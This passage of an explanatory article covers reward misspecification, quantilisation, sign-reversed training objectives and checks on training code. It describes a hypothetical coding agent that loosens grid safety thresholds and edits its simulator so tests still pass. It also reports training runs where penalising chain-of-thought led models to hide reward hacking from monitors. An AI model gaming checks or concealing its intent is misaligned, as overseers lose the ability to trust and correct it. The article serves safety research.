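bits. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to point to one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because that outcome may turn out to be impossible. The designers don't know in advance which ones will be possible, so the objective needs a long list of alternatives.

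If one outcome in a billion is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designers want a safe result 90% of the time, the formula gives about 26 billion bits, or 3.3 gigabytes, roughly the size of a downloaded film. Marklund and colleagues estimate millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. But the formula requires only enough information to find some safe outcome, which is about 30 bits when one in a billion is safe. Their figure follows only if safe outcomes are so rare that locating one takes terabytes.

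The model also assumes that knowing one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. But a person who says "don't start a fire" rules out an enormous number of outcomes in four words. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that are all equally good or bad. They argue that grouping outcomes need not shrink the factor 1/a, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The extended theorem still assumes that the groups are independent of one another, however, and it is hard to say how many independent groups human wishes would require.

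In their example of how such an objective might fail, a utility company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs a power grid, and rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds so that these shutdowns stop, and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could revise the objective to rule out this trick, but it would have to anticipate the others too.

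A less capable agent might never have found the trick. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits of information the designers supply, there is some objective with which an agent does better than it would with no information, provided the optimisation pressure (how hard the agent searches for high scores) is at the right level. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, doesn't specify what that level is.

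### When learning tolerates noise

Training often succeeds with noisy feedback, which may seem to contradict these results. The difference is that a learner can average over many examples. Suppose a grader marks answers right or wrong but reverses its verdict with probability ε, whatever the answer. A method that gives the right answer with probability a then earns an average reward of

ε + (1 − 2ε)a

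As long as the grader's error rate ε is below one half, a better method still gets more reward. At ε = 0.3, the differences between methods shrink to 40% of their true size, so the learner needs roughly six times as many examples to detect them. Above one half the order reverses, as if the reward function had the wrong sign. These results hold only if the errors don't favour particular answers. If the grader always approves of answers that end in "certainly", the learner will learn to end its answers that way, and more training will make its answers worse.

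In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested how well language models learn from unreliable warnings. The models planned moves in five small grid worlds where the visible score could reward unsafe behaviour. After each attempt, the model received a one-bit warning for every dangerous step, with no explanation. After each round of three attempts, it rewrote its own list of rules. With accurate warnings, it usually found the safe behaviour within two rounds.

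Gallego then added false warnings on up to half of the safe steps and told the model only that warnings might occasionally be noisy. At the highest rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6's true score fell by just 15% on average. One of the model's rules was to call an action dangerous only if it had triggered warnings at the same position in at least two attempts.

That average makes the method look more robust than it was. In two of the five worlds, Claude could reach the same score without any warnings, so losing them would have cost nothing. In the other three, the warnings had made a difference:

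| World | Accurate warnings | False warnings on half of safe steps | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box without trapping it | 43 | 35 | 35 to 38 |
| Behaving the same without a supervisor | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Leaving an off switch alone | 42 | 42 | 38 |

In the first two cases, the noise removed all the benefit of the warnings. The off switch was an easier case because the dangerous action was stepping on one tile.

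The noise was also limited to false alarms. Every dangerous step still produced a warning, so a step that passed even once without a warning had to be safe. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, which would remove that certainty. Real warnings would probably include both kinds of error, because a person watching for dangers can easily overlook one.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes a method that gives less weight to rewards the learner has reason to doubt. The method trains several estimates of an action's value, collects several ratings of it, and discounts the reward when the estimates or the ratings disagree among themselves. With 10% to 30% noise in the ratings, it kept safety violations near zero, while violations rose steadily under the comparison methods. The raters were simulated, and the method relies on disagreement to detect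 errors, so ratings that are all based on the same mistyped target of 61 degrees would not reveal the mistake.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

If searching harder for the highest score also finds the largest errors, searching less hard can make a system safer. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search and provides a guarantee. The system starts from ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in its place. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

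Picking from the top 1% can make an ordinary action at most 100 times as likely as before, because the system spreads all its choices over actions that used to make up 1% of the total. For any q,

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

With q = 0.01, a harm that ordinary actions cause one time in a million occurs at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee holds however wrong the scores are, and it doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful.

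It also limits how much options are overrated. Among equally good options with standard normal noise, the top 1% are overrated by 2.7 standard deviations on average, whether the system compares thousands of options or billions. In the mistyped thermostat example, if the bedroom is between 12 and 18 degrees on ordinary nights, a controller that wrongly aims for 61 will choose the temperature of one of the warmest ordinary nights. The sleeper who wanted 16 gets a room about 2 degrees too warm instead of 45.

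Everitt and colleagues used a version that picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Under their simplifying assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the loss to about 6% of the maximum reward. Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random.

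They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table compares Q-learning, a standard method that seeks the highest observed reward, with quantilisation at a threshold of 0.8. The last column shows the average reward from picking uniformly at random among the tiles above the threshold.

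| Goal tiles | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilisation, true reward | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the results were close to those expected. With one, quantilisation did far worse than choosing evenly between the goal tile and the corrupt tile, perhaps because the agent often settled on the corrupt tile before finding the goal tile. An even choice would still have lost half the reward, so the method needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones.

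#### What it costs

Picking at random from the top 1% of options, instead of taking the best-scoring one, gives up some quality. If true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of a million options is about 3.4 better than average, while a random pick from the top 1% is about 1.9 better. The loss is greatest on tasks that ordinary actions almost never accomplish. If one ordinary attempt in a million would solve a problem, picking from the top 1% will solve it at most one time in 10,000, because it makes any outcome, including a harmful one, at most 100 times more likely.

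Ordinary actions also have to be quite safe already. If one ordinary clean-up command in 100 deletes somebody's home folder, setting q = 0.01 guarantees nothing, because the upper limit on the probability of such a deletion is 100%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but requires a good supply of ordinary plans.

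The essay itself raises two further objections. First, the method doesn't specify how small q should be, and a designer who gets better results by lowering it has no obvious reason to stop. Second, the system might solve its problem by building or running another system that maximises without restraint. This was an unusual action when few such systems existed, but as people get used to handing work to agents, delegation becomes one of the ordinary actions from which the system chooses.

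### Planning for the worst correlated objective

A system can also stay close to ordinary behaviour only as far as its objective deserves. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which trains a system against the worst of a set of plausible rewards, fills that set with every reward that has a chosen correlation r with the stated one during some reference behaviour. If the true reward is in the set, the improvement over the reference behaviour, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

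r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the improvement in the stated reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the system has moved from the reference behaviour. The first term is the part of the gain that the correlation supports. The second is the most that could go wrong given how much the behaviour has changed.

The formula can also show how good an objective must be for quantilisation to be sure of helping. For a single choice from the top fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the stated reward follows a bell curve, the guaranteed improvement is positive only above these correlations:

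| Fraction chosen from | Smallest correlation that guarantees an improvement |
|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.99 |

A designer who trusts the objective only moderately should therefore optimise only mildly. This assumes worst-case errors, and milder errors would allow stronger optimisation. Quantilisation limits harm even if the objective has zero correlation with the true goal, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

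In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference behaviour but relies on a single stated reward. This is unsurprising, because the new method is built to maximise worst-case return. The paper also reports higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets designers see which features the worst case exploits.

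The weak point is the correlation r, which the designers have to supply without knowing the true reward and which describes only behaviour they have already seen. If the bedroom has never been warmer than 16 degrees, the formulas −|T − 16| and −|T − 61| rise and fall together on every recorded night, so their correlation is 1. Above 16 degrees, the first formula falls while the second keeps rising until 61. The guarantee covers only behaviour within the recorded range. A controller kept within that range will leave the room at 16 degrees or below, but if a designer sees the perfect correlation and removes the limit, the controller will heat the room to 61.

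## Bugs in training objectives: reversed signs and misapplied penalties

One wrong character in a program can reverse an objective. If the heating controller's reward function, r = −|T − 16|, loses its minus sign, a training program that maximises it will search for the worst result as effectively as it would have searched for the best.

### The sign reversal of 2019

OpenAI had such a bug in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books cheerfully. Raters saw four continuations of each passage and picked the most positive and happy one. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model that gave each text a score r. They then trained GPT-2 to maximise

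R = r − β · log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term is the usual KL penalty, with strength β. One of its purposes is to keep the text fluent, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025).

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. GPT-2 learned to write fluent text of the kind the raters were supposed to like least. The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

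It may seem odd that the text stayed fluent after the penalty changed sign. The account makes sense if one reversal applied to the whole of R, penalty included, and the other applied to the penalty alone. The penalty then changed sign twice and ended up the right way round. Writing K for log(π / ρ), there are four possibilities:

| Whole of R reversed | Penalty reversed | Training maximises | Likely text |
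|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | r − βK | Fluent and cheerful |
| Yes | No | −r + βK | Gibberish |
| No | Yes | r + βK | Gibberish |
| Yes | Yes | −r − βK | Fluent and as bad as possible |

A single reversal rewards the trained model for moving away from the original model. Nearly all strings of tokens are very unlikely under the original model, so the trained model can earn this reward by writing nonsense. Even removing the penalty ruined the text. In one such test, GPT-2 produced "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

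A reversed penalty would probably have done more damage than a missing one, because the researchers' software adjusted β automatically. Whenever the model strayed too far, the software raised β by up to 2% per update to pull it back. With the sign reversed, a higher β would push the model further away, and the software would raise β again.

With both signs reversed, the optimization still worked as well as intended. Ideally, the intended training would give each text a probability proportional to ρ · e^(r/β). The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes this training as Bayesian inference, in which the original model, ρ, is the prior and the reward, r, acts as evidence. The bug changed the formula to ρ · e^(−r/β), so GPT-2 kept its knowledge of English but learned the opposite of what the raters meant.

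### Google's misapplied penalty

A penalty can also have the right sign but apply to the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

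If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by not cheating or by not writing about it. If cheating still earns a better score on the task, cheating without mentioning it earns more reward. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it, although this is only one small comparison.

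Researchers had already seen this effect when they applied such pressure on purpose. OpenAI had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning and actions during training, and GPT-4o was good at catching attempts to get round programming tests. But OpenAI found that training the reasoning to look acceptable did not remove all misbehaviour and could teach a model to hide its intent. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's advice against putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

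### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

GPT-2 trained on a reversed objective could do little worse than write offensive text. In his 2017 essay *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky considers the same error in an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. If its objective were V, an exact account of everything people value, changing one sign would give −V. An AI that doesn't care about people might kill them to use their resources, but one that maximises −V would have a reason to keep them alive and suffering.

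Yudkowsky therefore proposes that a design should be far enough from any design whose outcome would be worse than extinction that no small change could turn one into the other. Extortion is another reason for this separation, because the most effective threat against an AI that cares about V is the worst outcome according to V.

Every calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. One could argue that AI designers should do the same. Yudkowsky accepts this approach for ordinary catastrophes, because anything powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to something that could destroy it. But outcomes worse than extinction are a much smaller set of possibilities, and an AI has to single them out to bring them about, so designers may be able to stay well away from them.

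#### Adding a harmless worst outcome

An apparently easy remedy is to give the AI the objective

U = V + W

where W makes some meaningless event the worst thing that can happen. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If a cosmic ray reverses U, the AI covers the universe with such paper. Everyone still dies, but nothing worse happens.

The algebra works only if producing the paper competes with harming people. Suppose W takes 1,000 points from the heating controller whenever its display shows a certain code. The reversed controller maximises

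|T − 16| + 1,000 (if the display shows the code)

It shows the code, which has no downside, and also overheats the bedroom. W can be a distraction only if it grows with every sheet of paper and a given amount of material counts for more as paper than as a means of harming people.

Yudkowsky rejects the proposal for another reason. The AI can work out that nobody would write this code on paper if its objective did not mention it. It can therefore best prevent the event by leaving W out of its next version, which removes the protection. A possible repair is to choose an event that would occasionally happen anyway, so the AI has a continuing reason to prevent it. Designers would have to set W low enough that the AI doesn't neglect V to prevent the event, but high enough to outweigh V if the sign changes.

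Errors that reverse only one component are harder to repair:

| Reversed part | Objective | What the AI pursues |
|---|---|---|
| All of U | −V − W | The harmless event |
| Only V | −V + W | The worst outcome for people |
| Only W | V − W | The harmless event |

W gives no protection if only V changes sign. It also adds a new way to fail, because if only W changes sign, an AI that would otherwise have worked properly fills the universe with paper. The 2019 bug was a partial reversal of this kind, since the raters' score ended up reversed but the penalty did not.

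#### Making the sign irrelevant

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone reveals little about preferences, suggested an objective that gives the same result with either sign. The AI maximises

X · U

where U measures how good the world is, from 0 to 1, and X is a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. For the heating controller, X could be a small light, with 1 for on and −1 for off. Normally the best score is 1, with the light on and the room at 16 degrees. If an error turns the objective into −XU, the best score is still 1, now with the light off and the room at 16 degrees.

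This also handles some partial reversals. If only U changes sign, the objective is X · (−U), which is again −XU. The same approach would even have worked in the 2019 run if the researchers had rescaled r to lie between 0 and 1 and let GPT-2 set X, perhaps by choosing between two opening symbols. With both signs reversed, GPT-2 would have maximised −XU − βK. Choosing X = −1 turns this into U − βK, the intended objective.

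The product does not help if U ranks the outcomes wrongly. Suppose a bug makes the reward model treat the raters' favourite outcome as the one they liked least, and the software then rescales its scores to lie between 0 and 1. The result is 1 − U instead of U. Both X(1 − U) and −X(1 − U) are highest when U is zero, so the AI aims for the worst outcome whichever sign the product has. The product also would not protect against an error in one term of U, such as the term for pain.

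X is also a new weak point. If the light breaks and stays off, X is stuck at −1, and even a bug-free controller does best by making U as low as possible. Armstrong later suggested letting X become a fixed historical fact shortly after the AI starts. After that, nobody could tamper with X, but the AI couldn't adjust it either. If X is fixed at 1 and the sign changes later, the AI maximises −U and can do no better than zero. This is no worse than extinction only if U already scores extinction at zero and gives worse outcomes no lower score. Even then, the AI has no reason to prefer extinction to other outcomes with the same score.

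#### Leaving the worst outcomes out

Yudkowsky prefers an objective that never describes the worst outcomes. An early AI would do limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. Its objective would not need to specify which side effects are worst, so people labeling examples could give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label.

The equivalent for the heating controller is to stop counting errors beyond two degrees:

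r = −min(|T − 16|, 2)

If the sign changes, 18 degrees is as good as 40, so the controller has no reason to go on heating.

The 2019 case shows that equal labels alone may not be enough. Raters picked only the best text in each group of four, so the other three received the same label. But if explicit text loses every time, the reward model learns to score it far below text that loses only sometimes. As a result, the rule meant to keep explicit text out made that text easier for the reversed training to find.

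A minimum score would have helped. If every text below some score had counted as equally bad, the reversed training would not have favored explicit text over merely gloomy text, and the penalty would have kept the two in roughly their original proportions.

As with any capped reward, the drawback is that the system cannot distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. The principle also implies that an early AI should not try to learn human values in general, because a full description of what people want also identifies what they would most hate. This conflicts with much of the work on inferring objectives from behaviour. By training on human writing, language models also learn what people fear. That knowledge isn't an objective, but these models can follow an instruction to do the opposite of something, so it may take less to make them pursue the worst outcomes than one would expect from their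 reward functions.

### Would anyone notice in time?

A common reply is that a reversed objective would disable the system before it could do harm. A robot that is rewarded from the start of training for falling never learns to walk. Reversing a trained system's goals could also disable it if it uses the same learned values to judge both its goals and the steps towards them, because it would then avoid useful ideas too.

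A reversed sign is less likely to make a system incompetent if the system learns its abilities separately from its goals. GPT-2 had learned English before it was trained on any reward, so the reversed reward redirected an existing skill. A system that plans each step anew from its objective would also keep its planning ability and use it to pursue the opposite goal.

People may also notice the bug early, and in 2019 anyone who had read a few samples would have noticed it. But even obvious errors can go unnoticed when nobody is watching, and misapplied penalties are not obvious. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes one that lasted through several models. A technical error let the reward function see about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (CoT), which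 is the model's written reasoning. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6.

OpenAI built an automatic detector, ran it on past training, and found similar errors, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI measured no large effect on how well people could monitor the models' reasoning. Redwood mostly agrees with its analysis but notes that the tests could miss a small, important change. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had marked it down each time, only 15 attempts in a million would have been involved. That is too few to move the overall measurements, but in a very large training run it might have been enough to teach the model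 to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood considers this sort of outcome unlikely.

The reply is therefore fairly convincing for complete reversals, if someone checks the output before the system can do damage. It is much weaker for misapplied penalties, which can make the output look better.

### Checks on training code

The 2019 bug came from a refactor, a change meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Programmers can test a refactor by calculating the rewards for the same few hundred texts before and after it. If any rewards differ, the refactor has gone wrong. This test would have caught the reversal before training began, though it can't find an error that was already in the old code.

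For new code, two tests distinguish all four combinations of signs in the 2019 objective. Raising r while holding the penalty K fixed should raise the total reward R, and raising K while holding r fixed should lower R. The code with the 2019 bug would have failed the first test but passed the second, so a programmer who checked only the penalty would have missed the bug. The tests should run the complete reward calculation, because a sign can be reversed when the terms are combined.

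These tests can't catch a cosmic ray that changes the sign later, but an error-detecting code on the stored value can.

During training, the software can compare the model with its original version. When Ziegler and colleagues collected ratings during a run, they also had raters compare two texts from the original model with two from the model in training. If the models were equally good, the chance of the newer one losing 20 comparisons in a row would be about one in a million. A program could stop the run at that point, even at night.

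In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a defect can pull the Andon cord to stop the production line. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for training, which would have let any rater halt their run. A false alarm wastes some computer time, but that is a small loss compared with a ruined run, so a company can let raters stop training on suspicion alone.

None of these checks would reliably find a penalty that applies to the wrong text. Redwood suggests having a person read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all examples wrongly include the model's reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one is 99.98%. That chance falls to 78% if the share is 1.5%, and to 1% if it is 0.01%, roughly the upper limit for the earlier error in Opus 4.6. That error was concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks even a few examples could have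 a real influence, so auditors should take extra samples there.

Software can check many more examples by changing only the reasoning and testing whether the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation. If it does, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It also estimates that a process for catching such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.
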